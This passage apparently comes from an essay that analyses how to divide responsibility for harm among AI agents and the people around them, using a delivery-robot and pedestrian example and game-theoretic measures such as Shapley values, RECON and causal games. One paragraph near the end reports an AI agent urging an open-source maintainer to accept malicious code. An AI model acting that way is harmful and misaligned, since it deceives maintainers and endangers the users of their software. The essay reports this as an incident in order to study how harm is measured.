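This is a strong answer, and it gets rid of the weight, but someone still has to say what the harm is. The pedestrian's injuries come to 4, and the cost of her care brings her total loss to 7. On a real pavement, only she would know that cost.

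*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) measures harm against a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that the analyst must specify. The measure takes the lower of the default and the wellbeing the person would have had under an alternative action, then subtracts the person's actual wellbeing. If the result is negative, the harm is zero, and if there are several alternatives, the largest result counts. For a pedestrian who loses 7, the harm can be as high as 7 if the default is no loss, but at most 2 if the analyst treats a loss of 5 as normal when sharing a pavement.

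*Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues for measuring harm against a default action rather than a default utility, using an example of theft. Alice hacks into Bob's credit card and steals K dollars, leaving him with 1. If the default action is to steal nothing, the harm is K. The formula of Beckers and colleagues gives K only if the analyst sets Bob's default utility at 1 + K or more.

The two definitions also give different totals in a medical example. Half the patients with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, while Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent, so 20 percent die under either treatment. *Counterfactual harm* compares each treatment with no treatment. Under its definition, Treatment 1 harms nobody and Treatment 2 harms 10 percent of patients, the ones it kills who would have recovered on their own. Beckers and colleagues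 compare all the options at once. They put the harm at 16 percent for Treatment 1, since some of the patients who die on it would have lived on Treatment 2, and at 20 percent for Treatment 2. Treatment 2 does more harm under both definitions, which is enough to choose a treatment but not to divide the total harm, because the definitions disagree about that total.

Adding harms across people brings back the comparison problem that using harm was supposed to avoid. Beckers and colleagues point out that a simple sum treats one person's harm of 1 as equal to another's, and they doubt that the sum is fair. Two policies may each cause one unit of harm to 1,000 people in a population of 100,000, but most of us would judge them differently if one picked its victims at random and the other harmed only members of a poor minority. Similarly, a policy certain to harm one known person has the same expected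 harm as one that exposes each of n people to a 1/n chance of the same harm. One proposed remedy adjusts the probabilities before adding, for example by giving small risks more weight. But people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them, so no single adjustment fits all their judgments. The pavement table already adds a small chance of a broken leg to a larger chance of a bruise, and a different way of adding them would change the 4.

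Suppose everyone accepts the figure of 4 anyway. The efficiency axiom requires the shares to add up to 4, and the pedestrian is one of the actors. The harm requires both her and the robot, so each adds 0 by joining first and 4 by joining last, and each gets a Shapley share of 2. Had she been Careless, the harm would have been 10 and each would get 5. The pedestrian gets half the responsibility for her own injury whether or not she took care. By the same reasoning, the child in Santa Monica would also get half.

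Giving a victim a share of the harm can be reasonable. Courts in many countries reduce an injured person's compensation, but only after finding that she was partly at fault, and the Shapley formula has no term for fault. If an auditor left the victim off the list of actors, the robot would get the whole harm in every case, including the full 10 when she was Careless and could have cut it to 4. Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they study cooperative decisions, in which the loss falls on the team as a whole rather than on a particular member.

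### RECON and the workers in the corridor

RECON, the method for warehouse robots, comes closest to putting this answer into practice. Its central monitor sets one joint penalty for a side effect, and the robots don't need to share any goal with the workers who can't get through the corridor. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume the monitor already has a model of the side effects and their penalties, which a designer builds in or the monitor learns from human feedback.

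To assign the blame, RECON first computes an intermediate score for each robot i:

bᵢ = ½ × (R\* + ε + R − mᵢ)

R is the current joint penalty and R\* is the largest possible one. The term mᵢ is the smallest penalty that robot i could have produced by changing only the features it controls, such as the size of the shelf it carries. The term ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Robot i's blame is R × bᵢ divided by the sum of all robots' scores. Rustagi and Saisubramanian say that this penalizes robots less when they are already doing their best.

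It does penalize them less, but not by much. Suppose the current and the largest possible penalty are both 10, and that one robot could remove the whole penalty and the other none of it. Ignoring ε, their scores are ½ × (10 + 10) = 10 and ½ × (10 + 0) = 5, so the second robot gets a third of the blame, or 3.33. A third is the lowest share it can get in a team of two, and its share rises toward one half as the current penalty shrinks.

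Larger teams make the problem worse. Suppose that in a team of 25, one robot could remove the penalty and the other 24 could do nothing. The one robot scores 10 and the others score 5 each, or 120 in total. The robot that could have prevented the harm therefore gets 10/130, or about 8 percent, of the blame, and the other 24 share the remaining 92 percent.

The ranking is still correct, and the simulations depended on it. Rustagi and Saisubramanian simulated teams of 25 robots in three grid worlds and varied the share that replanned from 10 to 100 percent, starting with the robots that had the most blame. In one world, where underwater robots carry chemical samples past coral, the penalty stopped falling once half the team had replanned. Running time rose roughly in proportion to the number of robots, for teams of up to 100.

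In the trial with two small wheeled robots, the version of RECON that did far better than the difference reward also extends penalties to situations the robots have not yet met. The comparison is somewhat unfair to difference rewards. RECON compares a robot's action with its best available alternative, but the modified difference reward in this test used the alternative with the highest penalty. Subtracting the highest penalty leaves the least blame, so the robots had little incentive to change their behavior.

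The workers' interests are represented only by the penalty function. In the warehouse simulation, the penalty depends on the sizes of the shelves and on how many robots are carrying them through the same corridor. Each additional robot adds less to the penalty, on the assumption that 11 robots block a corridor about as badly as 10. The penalty has no term for the workers, so it is the same whether five people are waiting or none. The formula treats the coral in the underwater world the same way. If the designer misjudged how much a blocked corridor matters to the workers, RECON would divide the wrong total, and nothing in the calculation would show the error.

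RECON also replaces the weight w, using a *slack*, the amount of task reward a robot may give up. Its robots put their tasks first and reduce side effects only within that slack. Rustagi and Saisubramanian assume that side effects don't get in the way of finishing the task, so their robots can usually avoid them without giving up much reward. The pavement robot would have to give up 8, so with any smaller slack it would go Fast no matter how badly it hurt the pedestrian.

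### Adding other people's returns to the agent's reward

*Be Considerate* (2022) does not divide blame at all. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues train a single agent and add to its reward an estimate of how well other people will do after it has finished. The agent collects its own reward at every step, multiplied by a "caring coefficient" α₁. At the last step it also receives

γ × α₂ × F(s′)

where γ is the discount for delay, s′ is the state in which the agent leaves the world, and α₂ is the caring coefficient for everybody else. F combines the returns that other people can expect from s′ on. Since the agent may not know what these people want, it works with a list of possible value functions and a probability for each.

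Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues try three versions of F: the average expected return, the worst return on the list, and a version that counts declines from the starting state but gives no credit for improvements. In one test, six agents take turns playing with a doll, and the first must decide where to leave it. With the average, it leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst return, it shortens the walk for whoever is farthest away. When only declines count, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for one of the six.

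The kitchen experiments show why it matters whose interests the agent considers. A robot cooks with peanuts before somebody with an allergy uses the kitchen. An ordinary agent leaves the mess. An agent that considers only its own possible future tasks takes one step to clean, which is enough for its own needs, but the next person still cannot cook. The considerate agent takes two steps and disinfects the kitchen.

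An earlier version of the paper also tests two agents acting at the same time. Both need a factory's only key to make a box, and each step carries a penalty of 1.

| Caring coefficient α₂ | Considerate agent's return | Other agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between about 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the coefficient α₂ is very low, the first agent leaves with the key. Returning it would lower that agent's reward by 1 and raise the other's by 90, so the first agent starts returning it once α₂ exceeds 1/90. When α₂ exceeds 1, the first agent waits and lets the other use the key first. The total reward is −58 whether the first agent returns the key or waits, so who should wait depends on α₂ and can't be settled by a plain sum.

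When an agent gives each person's interests a separate coefficient, a high coefficient for one person can harm another. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, retell an example in which an agent and a man named Bob both want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses Alice's flowers. She loses 20 if anyone tramples them. With a coefficient of 0 for Alice, the agent walks through the flowers, and with 1 it goes around. With 10, it spends 50 on a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too, even though the agent cares about him as much as about itself. Alamdari and colleagues suggest other ways to set the balance, such as giving larger coefficients to whoever expects the lowest return, or holding a vote within each group.

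In the pavement example, this approach leads back to the first calculation. If the pedestrian is always Careful, a robot with equal coefficients gets 3 for going Fast and −2 for going Slow, so it learns to go Fast. It slows down only if its coefficient for her is above 8/3. The approach avoids the problem of the victim's share because it divides nothing. For the same reason, it can help a designer who wants a gentler robot, but it gives an insurer no figure for the robot's part in an injury.

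Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge the problem of scale and say it may be hard to find coefficients that correct for it. They also warn that a wrong list of value functions can make the agent behave harmfully, and that an agent may put off finishing its task to avoid a final penalty. Their setup fits bystanders better than a team model does, because they assume that the designer can neither control the other people nor give them incentives. But they also assume that those people follow fixed policies, and in most of the experiments the others act only after the agent has finished. In the test with simultaneous action, the researchers programmed the other agent to wait at the key store when the key is missing.

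## What harm would have occurred without some of the actors

To divide the 4 units of harm in Fast/Careful by Shapley value, an auditor also needs a value for the harm that would occur with only the robot, with only the pedestrian, and with neither. None of these three situations happened, and their values depend on what the auditor assumes an absent actor is doing.

Slow is a reasonable baseline for the robot, because its operator could have set it to go Slow. A street "without" the pedestrian might be one where she stayed at home and nobody could get hurt, one where she is present and behaves in some standard way, or one where she is present and decides for herself.

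### How researchers leave an agent out of a team

Designers of multi-agent systems face a milder form of the problem, because a simulated agent usually has to do something even when it isn't in the group. *Collective eXplainable AI* tests three options for the missing agent, which can do nothing (a *no-op*), act at random, or copy the actions of a randomly chosen agent that is still in the group. The coalition value is the total reward the team collects in a run.

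In one test, three predators with speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0 chased a prey. Their Shapley values followed the same order as their speeds and the number of times each caught the prey. Only the predators received shares of the credit. The prey, which gains by escaping, was part of the environment, as the enemy units were in COMA's StarCraft battles.

The other test used Harvest, a social dilemma in which six agents pick apples on a small map. A tree stops producing once the agents have taken all its apples, so each agent gains by picking more but everyone loses if nobody holds back. One agent wandered without picking anything, and its share was close to zero. When the researchers removed it from the map, the team's reward stayed at about 450 and the other agents' shares hardly changed, which supports the claim that the share had measured something real.

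The size of the shares depended heavily on the substitute. In Harvest, the shares calculated with idle substitutes differed by 73.1 reward units on average from those calculated with copied actions, which is about as much as an average agent's whole share (75, from 450 split among six agents). Shares calculated with copied and random actions differed by only 20.5. The paper's explanation is that a substitute moving without purpose does damage, such as stripping a tree, which lowers the rewards of groups that are supposed to lack the agent it replaces. The paper therefore calls the idle substitute the most faithful of the three.

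This argument works when an idle agent doesn't affect anyone else. But a pedestrian who stops is still in the robot's way, and in the pavement example stopping is part of being Careful. If Careful is her no-op, the robot's share of the 4 is 3 and hers is 0. If a random substitute that is Careful half the time replaces her, the robot's share is 4 and hers is −2. Copying works only if she copies another pedestrian, since a delivery robot's actions make no sense for her. The result then depends on how careful other pedestrians are.

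According to the paper, the method also applies only to cooperative teams, and it produces an average over many runs, so it can't explain a single run or action. The harm figures in the pavement table are averages too, but an insurer usually has to settle one collision.

### Three versions of a street without the pedestrian

All three calculations below use Slow as the robot's reference action. "Robot alone" means that the robot goes Fast, as it did, and the auditor does not fix the pedestrian's action at the one she took. "Pedestrian alone" means that she is Careful, as she was, while the robot goes Slow.

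| What the pedestrian does when the auditor leaves her out | Neither | Robot alone | Pedestrian alone | Both | Robot's share | Pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is Careless | 3 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −4 |
| She is absent, so there is no harm | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| She chooses for herself | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | −1 |

If the pedestrian's reference action is Careless, the robot adds 10 − 3 = 7 units of harm when it joins first and 4 − 1 = 3 when it joins last, for an average of 5. The pedestrian adds 1 − 3 = −2 when she joins first and 4 − 10 = −6 when she joins last, for an average of −4. The robot's share is more than the 4 units of harm that occurred because it includes part of the harm she averted. Under the efficiency axiom, the two shares add up to only 1, which is those 4 units minus the 3 that a Slow robot and a Careless pedestrian would have produced anyway.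 Neither share includes those 3 units, although they are real injuries.

If leaving the victim out means that she isn't there, a Fast robot alone harms nobody. The robot adds 0 by joining first and 3 by joining last, so its share is 1.5. The victim adds 1 by walking into the path of a Slow robot and 4 by walking into the path of a Fast one, so her share is 2.5. She is assigned more than 60 percent of the harm for being there. In the previous section, which treated the robot as absent too, each had a share of 2. Replacing an absent robot with a Slow one raises her share because it then includes half of the harm that a Slow robot would have done to her. Her conduct hardly affects the proportion. If she had been Careless, the harm would have been 10 and her share 6.5.

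In the remaining version, the pedestrian responds to the robot as she normally would, so the result is 4 (Fast/Careful) with the robot alone and 3 (Slow/Careless) with neither actor. The robot adds 1 or 3, an average of 2, and the pedestrian adds −2 or 0, an average of −1. She gets no credit for being Careful beside the Fast robot, because she would have done that anyway. The −2 comes from the "pedestrian alone" entry, where she is Careful beside a Slow robot, which this pedestrian would never do.

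If the robot also chose for itself whenever the auditor didn't hold it to its action, which might seem fairer, the result would be Fast/Careful every time. All four coalition values would then be 4, and both shares would be 0. The robot gets a share only if somebody holds it to a standard that its operator would not have chosen.

Each row satisfies all four of Shapley's axioms for its own list of coalition values, so the axioms can't be used to choose between rows. The delivery robot's operator would do best with "Absent", which gives the robot 1.5, and a claimant would do best with "Careless", which gives the robot 5. To defend a figure, an auditor has to justify the choice of row on other grounds, such as what the law expects of people on a pavement.

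### When a group's result depends on the people outside it

The trouble with "robot alone" is what game theorists call an *externality*, an effect that people outside a group have on the group's result. *The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (Skibski, Michalak and Wooldridge, 2018) gives the example of smartphone makers who agree on a common operating system and win customers from their competitors. How much the competitors can earn then depends on an alliance they are not part of. The ordinary Shapley value assumes there are no such effects, because it assigns each group a single number whatever outsiders do.

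A *partition function*, which Thrall and Lucas introduced in 1963, assigns each group of actors a value that depends on how everyone else is grouped. With three actors, the robot alone gets two values, one for when the other two act together and one for when they act separately. This describes the situation more accurately, but it makes "removing" an actor ambiguous. In *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*, Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) give the example of a market with four identical firms. If firm 4 had never existed, the other three could form a cartel and earn a quarter of a fixed amount that depends on demand and costs. If firm 4 exists but stays outside the cartel, it keeps selling, and the cartel earns only a ninth of that amount. They say a removed player "casts a shadow" on the game that remains.

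The versions of the street differ in the same way. "Absent" corresponds to a firm that never existed. In the other two versions, the pedestrian is outside the group but still on the pavement, and what she does still affects the harm. A simulator can produce either kind of street, as in the Harvest experiments, which first replaced an agent and later removed it from the map. The two gave nearly the same result in Harvest because the agent was doing nothing useful. A pedestrian's presence makes a large difference, since without her there is no injury.

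### Guesses about what outsiders do

The full list of coalition values is usually called a *characteristic function*. When the actors are people or firms who make their own choices, an analyst has to derive this list from their possible actions and payoffs, which requires an assumption about what actors outside the coalition will do. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept for Normal Form Games* (Chakrabarti, Gilles and Mallozzi, 2024) compares the main derivations, which economists label with Greek letters.

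| Characteristic function | What the people outside the group do |
|---|---|
| Alpha | They see what the group does, then do whatever leaves it worst off |
| Beta | They commit to whatever leaves the group worst off, and the group then does the best it can |
| Gamma | Each of them separately does what is best for himself or herself |
| Delta | They act as one group and do what is best for themselves jointly |

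Alpha and beta both assume hostile outsiders but differ in who moves first. Suppose that a pedestrian and a malicious robot can each take the left or the right side of a pavement, and that a collision gives her a payoff of −10. If she must pick a side before the robot does, the robot hits her, so her alpha value is −10. If the robot must pick first, she takes the other side, so her beta value is 0. Gamma and delta differ only when there are at least two outsiders. If two rival companies' robots share the pavement with her, each robot maximizes its own company's earnings under gamma, while both maximize the companies' combined earnings under delta.

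The letters are not entirely standard. *A substitute for the classical Neumann–Morgenstern characteristic function in cooperative differential games* (Gromova, Marova and Gromov, 2019) uses "delta" for a function in which outsiders keep doing what they did in the *Nash equilibrium*, a situation in which nobody can gain by changing only their own action. In the pavement example, the Nash equilibrium is Fast/Careful.

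Several of these assumptions give shares that have already appeared. An auditor who counts harm as the group's loss and takes alpha literally must assume that the pedestrian does whatever makes the harm largest, which is to be Careless, so the robot gets 5. Under gamma, she does what is best for her, and the robot gets 2. Under the delta of Gromova and colleagues, she stays Careful throughout, and the robot gets 3, as it did with the no-op. She is not at home under any of the functions.

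Taken literally, alpha assumes that a pedestrian would get herself hurt to make the robot's record worse. Gromova and colleagues report the same objection from economists, who find it unlikely that outsiders would act solely to reduce a group's payoff. They defend the practice on the grounds that a characteristic function describes hypothetical contests that will never take place, so the exact rules don't matter in principle, and an analyst may choose rules that are easy to compute or mathematically convenient. They regard gamma as perhaps the most realistic option but set it aside because it requires solving a separate equilibrium problem for almost every group, which means more than a thousand problems with ten actors. Their defence suits partners who want a workable rule for sharing a profit they have agreed to pool, but in a dispute over an injury, the characteristic function determines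 how much somebody owes.

Their own example shows that the shares can depend on the rules. Several companies or countries earn money by polluting, and each bears a cost that grows with the total pollution. Cooperating means cutting emissions. For three players, Gromova and colleagues calculate the Shapley value of the joint result under alpha, their delta and two further functions, zeta and eta. Under zeta, the group's members emit what the full agreement requires while the outsiders try to hurt them. Under eta, the outsiders keep to their equilibrium emissions instead. Alpha and delta give one set of shares, and zeta and eta give another. By their formulas, a company that suffers almost no harm from pollution itself gets what it could earn by polluting without limit under zeta and eta. Alpha and delta add part of what the others save when it cuts back. Its payment therefore depends on an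 assumption about emissions that would have occurred only if the agreement had collapsed.

All of these functions are awkward for dividing a past harm because they set the value of the full group to the best total its members could have reached together. On the pavement, the smallest harm that the robot and the pedestrian could have reached together is 1, with Slow/Careful. The functions would divide that 1, but the auditor has to divide the 4 that occurred.

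Outsiders can also have several stable responses to a group's action, or none. Chakrabarti and colleagues study a function called lambda, in which the group moves first and the outsiders respond. Earlier work assumed that the outsiders always have exactly one stable response, which Chakrabarti and colleagues describe as a severe restriction. Their generalization uses whichever stable response suits the group best, and assigns a value of minus infinity if none exists. If two pedestrians meet on a narrow pavement as a robot approaches, either might step aside, and the harm may depend on which one does. A rule that always picks the response most favourable to the robot's group would understate the harm the robot risked.

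### Averages over the guesses

Another way to deal with uncertainty about outsiders is to average over everything they might do, as several *extended Shapley values* do. They turn the partition function into an ordinary list of coalition values, by picking or averaging over arrangements of the outsiders, and then apply Shapley's formula. *Complexity of Computing the Shapley Value in Games with Externalities* (Skibski, 2019) compares five of these values, which put very different weights on the same arrangements.

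Suppose a fast robot approaches two pedestrians, who may or may not warn each other. The harm is 4 if they do and 10 if they don't. The coalition value for the robot alone depends on the probability that the rule assigns to a warning.

| Extended value | Weight on the pedestrians acting together | Harm for the robot alone |
|---|---|---|
| McQuillin | 1 | 4 |
| Stochastic Shapley | 1/2 | 7 |
| Hu–Yang | 2/5 | 7.6 |
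| Externality-free | 0 | 10 |

With three actors, the value for the robot alone has a weight of ⅓ in the robot's share. If the other coalition values stay the same, the robot's share is therefore 2 units higher under the externality-free value than under McQuillin's, and each pedestrian's share is 1 lower. Skibski's fifth rule, Myerson's, gives some arrangements negative weight, so it isn't an average.

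The disagreement grows with the number of outsiders. Skibski lists the weights for a group of two with four outsiders. The stochastic Shapley value puts 25 percent of the weight on all four acting together and about 4 percent on all four acting separately. The Hu–Yang value gives about 2.5 percent and 13 percent. Both sets of weights come from mathematical schemes for forming groups at random, not from observing people.

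Shapley's axioms don't determine which of these schemes to use. Skibski and colleagues imagine people leaving a meeting place one at a time, with each person joining a group outside or starting a new one with some probability. An actor's marginal contribution is the average loss to those still inside when the actor leaves. They prove that exactly one value satisfies the four axioms for each consistent set of these probabilities. An auditor who accepts the axioms must still choose the probabilities, and a null player under one choice may have a positive share under another.

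Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2024), in *Random partitions, potential, value, and externalities*, concede that no extension of the Shapley value has become standard, but they show that only the stochastic Shapley value meets a set of conditions, including that the value of a game follow from a random division of all the players into groups and that a player who adds nothing receive nothing. The random division works like seating in a restaurant where each new guest is equally likely to sit next to any guest already there or to take an empty table. They also find that removing one player can turn another, who until then contributed nothing, into a player who contributes something, although that player still receives zero. This is a good argument for people who want an extension that keeps the best properties of Shapley's theory, but it gives an accident investigator no reason to think that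 pedestrians divide themselves into groups in this way.

### Deriving the values from threats

The Harsanyi–Shapley value requires no reference action and no assumption about how outsiders split into groups. John Harsanyi proposed it in 1963, and Kohlberg and Neyman later gave it a simple formula and showed that it is the only value satisfying a set of axioms. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (Chen, Richley and colleagues, 2026) restates the formula and extends it to games that unfold over time, focusing on players who can pay each other to cooperate.

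Each group's value is its *threat power*, the result of an imagined contest against the other players in which both sides play as well as they can. The group tries to maximize its own total payoff minus the others' total, and the others try to minimize that difference. The group of all players has no opponent, so its value is the largest total payoff. With two players, each player's share is half the sum of that largest total and the player's own threat power. With more players, the formula averages the threat powers of all the groups that contain the player, giving each size of group equal weight.

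On the pavement, the operator's payoff minus the pedestrian's is 10 − (−10) = 20 for Fast/Careless and 10 − (−7) = 17 for Fast/Careful. For Slow, it is 5 if she is Careless and 6 if she is Careful. The operator maximizes this difference by choosing Fast, and her best reply is Careful, so the operator's threat power is 17 and hers is −17. The largest combined payoff is 3, from Fast/Careful.

- The operator's value is ½ × (3 + 17) = 10.
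- The pedestrian's value is ½ × (3 − 17) = −7.

These are the payoffs they get without any agreement, so nobody has to pay anybody. The pedestrian's injuries lower her own payoff and raise the operator's threat power, because the operator gains in the contest by making her worse off.

The effect is clearer with a heavier robot. Suppose the pedestrian now loses 20 if the robot goes Fast while she is Careful, and even more if she is Careless, and everything else stays the same. The operator's threat power rises to 10 + 20 = 30. The largest total is now −1, from Slow/Careless, so under the agreement the robot goes Slow. The operator's value is ½ × (−1 + 30) = 14.5 and the pedestrian's is ½ × (−1 − 30) = −15.5. Going Slow earns the operator only 2, so the pedestrian must pay it 12.5 not to run her down. Because the formula counts the power to harm as bargaining strength, a more dangerous robot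 earns its operator more.

The same logic can favour her. If, in the original example, she could also block the pavement at a cost of 4 to herself, leaving the operator with nothing, the operator's threat power would fall from 17 to 4. The operator's value would drop to 3.5 and hers would rise to −0.5, so the operator would have to pay her 6.5. This change comes only from her ability to reduce the operator's payoff, since her injuries have the same causes in both cases.

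This is a sensible account of what a neutral mediator might expect two bargainers to settle on. One of its axioms is *balanced threats*, which in Chen and colleagues' version gives all players equal values if no group has any threat power over the rest. Another, individual rationality, ensures that nobody gets less than they could secure alone. On the original pavement the pedestrian could secure −7 by being Careful, so this axiom guarantees her no more than that.

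Chen and colleagues define two versions of the value for *stochastic games*, in which the players act repeatedly and their actions change the state. HS-S computes each group's threat power over the whole future, as if the group and its opponents opposed each other forever. Coco-S applies the original formula at each state, treating it as a one-off game whose payoffs include the discounted value of what comes next. It also specifies a payment for each player at each state, equal to the player's value minus what the player would earn from the cooperative action. These payments add up to zero.

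The two versions always give the same result with two players but can differ with three. In the paper's counterexample, one player gets less under Coco-S. In tests on standard games such as a repeated game of Chicken, the versions usually put the same player in the stronger position, but the amounts sometimes differed a good deal, especially in asymmetric games. A robot among several pedestrians is in an asymmetric game with more than two players, so an auditor who accepted threats as the basis for shares would still have to choose between the versions.

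### Passers-by and the group of everybody

Most of this theory rests on two assumptions. One is *superadditivity*, which means that when two separate groups merge, the value of the merged group is at least the sum of their separate values. Gromova and colleagues describe it as an incentive for players to form ever larger groups. Game theorists once required it of every characteristic function, but now treat it as a property that only some have. The alpha and zeta functions are always superadditive, but the delta and eta functions may not be.

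In an example from Chakrabarti and colleagues, either of two players can earn ¼ by moving first while the other responds. Together they can also earn at most ¼, so no division of that amount gives both players their separate values. Each separate value assumes that the player moves first, which can't be true of both at once.

On the original pavement, the operator can secure 10 and the pedestrian −7. Together they can reach 3, which is exactly the sum of what they can secure alone. Gromova and colleagues call such a game inessential, since nobody can profit from forming a group. The operator and the pedestrian therefore have no gain to divide, even though she is still being hurt.

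With the heavier robot, merging would produce a gain, because the separate values of 10 and −20 add up to −10 and together they could reach −1. To get this gain, they would have to agree on a payment and trust each other to keep the agreement, all in the moment when she first sees the robot. Business partners can do this, but a passer-by generally can't, and the robot may have no way to negotiate.

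The other assumption is that everyone ends up in a single group, the *grand coalition*. Skibski and colleagues note that this assumption is customary, and Lim (2023), in *Hodge Allocation for Cooperative Rewards*, points out that the Shapley value applies only under it. The assumption fits a team, whose members all work on the same task by design. In the formula it appears as the final step, where the last actor joins and the group's value becomes the total to divide. In the pavement case, this step treats a pedestrian as "joining" the robot in producing her own injury.

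Lim relaxes the assumption. In his version, players can leave a group as well as join it, and every player has a value at each stage, including those outside the group. In a game where two players produce 1 together and nothing apart, each gets ½ once both have joined, as in Shapley's theory. When only player 1 has joined, Lim's rule gives player 1 a value of ¼ and player 2 a value of −¼. The rule therefore covers partnerships that never become complete. But it still needs a value for each group and a process in which players join or leave a common enterprise. The pedestrian's only connection with the operator is that its robot was coming towards her, so they have no common enterprise to join or leave.

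## People who change their behaviour in response to the AI

The pedestrian isn't cooperating with the robot, but she does react to it. At each step, difference rewards and COMA make a *fixed-action comparison*, which changes the robot's action and keeps hers the same. A *with-response comparison* changes the robot's action and then lets her choose again. The two give different figures for the robot's part in her injuries, and including the burden of her precautions gives a third.

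### Three figures for one robot

| What the auditor compares | With the Fast robot | With a Slow robot | Robot's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, if she stays Careful | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Injuries, if she chooses again | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Injuries and care, if she chooses again | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The figure of 3 is right when the robot would have slowed down too late for her to react. Suppose that two seconds before the robot reaches her, a software fault makes it ignore a command to slow down. She has already stopped and looked, so without the fault the expected harm would have been 1. An engineer tracing the fault's effect would want the figure of 3, and so would an insurer settling that one collision.

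If a city made every delivery robot go Slow, recorded harm from injuries would fall by only 1 unit. Slower robots would remove 3 units if pedestrians stayed as careful as before, but pedestrians would relax and add 2 back. The operator would favour the figure of 1 because it is the smallest. This figure correctly forecasts injuries, but it leaves out what pedestrians give up to avoid being hurt.

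The robot's speed makes her 4 units worse off, counting 1 unit of extra injury and the 3 units of care that she would not have taken beside a Slow robot. A claimant would favour this figure. Including her care doesn't change the fixed-action figure, because that figure assumes she takes the same care at both speeds, and 7 − 4 is still 3.

If she does what is best for herself, choosing again beside a Slow robot can't raise her loss. Here it lowers her loss from 4 to 3, which widens the gap between Fast and Slow from 3 to 4. So when an auditor counts everything she loses, the with-response figure is never smaller than the figure that keeps the action she took. By the same reasoning, it is never larger than the figure that keeps the action she would take beside a Slow robot, which here is 10 − 3 = 7. These limits don't apply if she misjudges the danger or if the auditor counts only injuries.

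Counting only injuries can even make a fast robot look protective. Suppose being careful meant a loss of 6 for her instead of 3, and cut the harm from a Fast robot to 2 instead of 4. She would still be Careful beside a Fast robot, because a total loss of 8 is better than 10, and Careless beside a Slow one. Her injuries would be 2 with the Fast robot and 3 with the Slow one, so the harm attributed to the robot would be −1, although its speed left her 5 units worse off overall.

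A person's care can prevent the whole harm. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, disclosed that an AI agent had urged the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code, which the maintainer refused after a student's warning, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026) reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm. A measure based on outcomes alone therefore attributes little or no harm to the agent, even though only the refusal prevented it. Counting the effort people spent checking the code would attribute a small amount of harm to the agent.

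### What people know when they choose

Whether the pedestrian would have chosen differently depends on what she would have known. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes this precise with *causal games*, which are diagrams of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing which influence which. For every decision, the paper adds another variable, the *decision rule*, which is the actor's policy for that decision.

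An intervention is a change imposed from outside. A *post-policy* intervention takes effect after all the actors have settled on their decision rules, so nobody can revise a rule in response. Actors know of a *pre-policy* intervention before they settle on their rules, so they can choose different ones. An analyst works out the result of a post-policy intervention by solving the original game and then altering the outcome, and the result of a pre-policy intervention by altering the game and then solving it. The distinction depends on what the actors know, not on who moves first.

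Suppose the robots come round a blind corner, so the pedestrian has to decide whether to take care before she sees one. She knows that this company's robots go Fast, so she is Careful, and the expected harm is 4. If one robot goes Slow without notice, she is still Careful and the expected harm is 1, so the harm attributed to the robot for going Fast is 4 − 1 = 3. If the company announces that all its robots will go Slow, she becomes Careless and the expected harm is 3, so the attributed harm is only 4 − 3 = 1. The expected harm is highest if she has learned that the robots go Slow and one goes Fast without notice, because she is Careless and the harm rises from 3 to 10.

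If no corner blocks the pedestrian's view of the robot, a post-policy intervention gives a different result from a fixed-action comparison. Her rule specifies what she does at each of the robot's speeds. Forcing one robot to go Slow doesn't change that rule, but the rule now makes her Careless, so the total harm is 3 and the harm attributed to the robot is 1. To attribute a harm of 3 to the robot, the auditor has to fix her action as well as the robot's. Difference rewards fix both, so they treat her as if she couldn't see the robot or had no time to react.

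People usually learn of a change because it is repeated. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a mouse that starts each round between two squares, one of which holds cheese. The mouse chooses left or right but slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70 percent of the time. If an experimenter reverses the odds in every round, so that the cheese is usually on the left, the mouse can learn to choose left and still get the cheese 70 percent of the time. If the experimenter reverses the odds for a single round after the mouse has finished learning, the mouse chooses right and has only a 30 percent chance of getting the cheese.

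Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Humans qualify because they usually adapt when told that the consequences of their actions have changed. A thermostat alone doesn't qualify, because it would keep switching on a heater that now cools the room, but a thermostat together with its designers does. Most trained policies are like the thermostat because they no longer learn, but the training process that produced them does adapt.

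The period a comparison covers affects whose responses an auditor should include. A delivery robot's software won't change when pedestrians become more careless, but its operator may release a new version. Over a single afternoon, it makes sense to let pedestrians respond and keep the robot's software fixed, but over several years the auditor may have to let the operator respond too.

### Changes that only some people know about

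Every actor knows about a pre-policy intervention, while no actor knows about a post-policy one. Real announcements usually reach only some people. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) extends the theory by specifying which changes each actor knows about. Its procedure applies the changes in stages. Actors who know about the fewest changes choose their rules first and keep them, and better-informed actors then choose theirs, taking the later changes into account.

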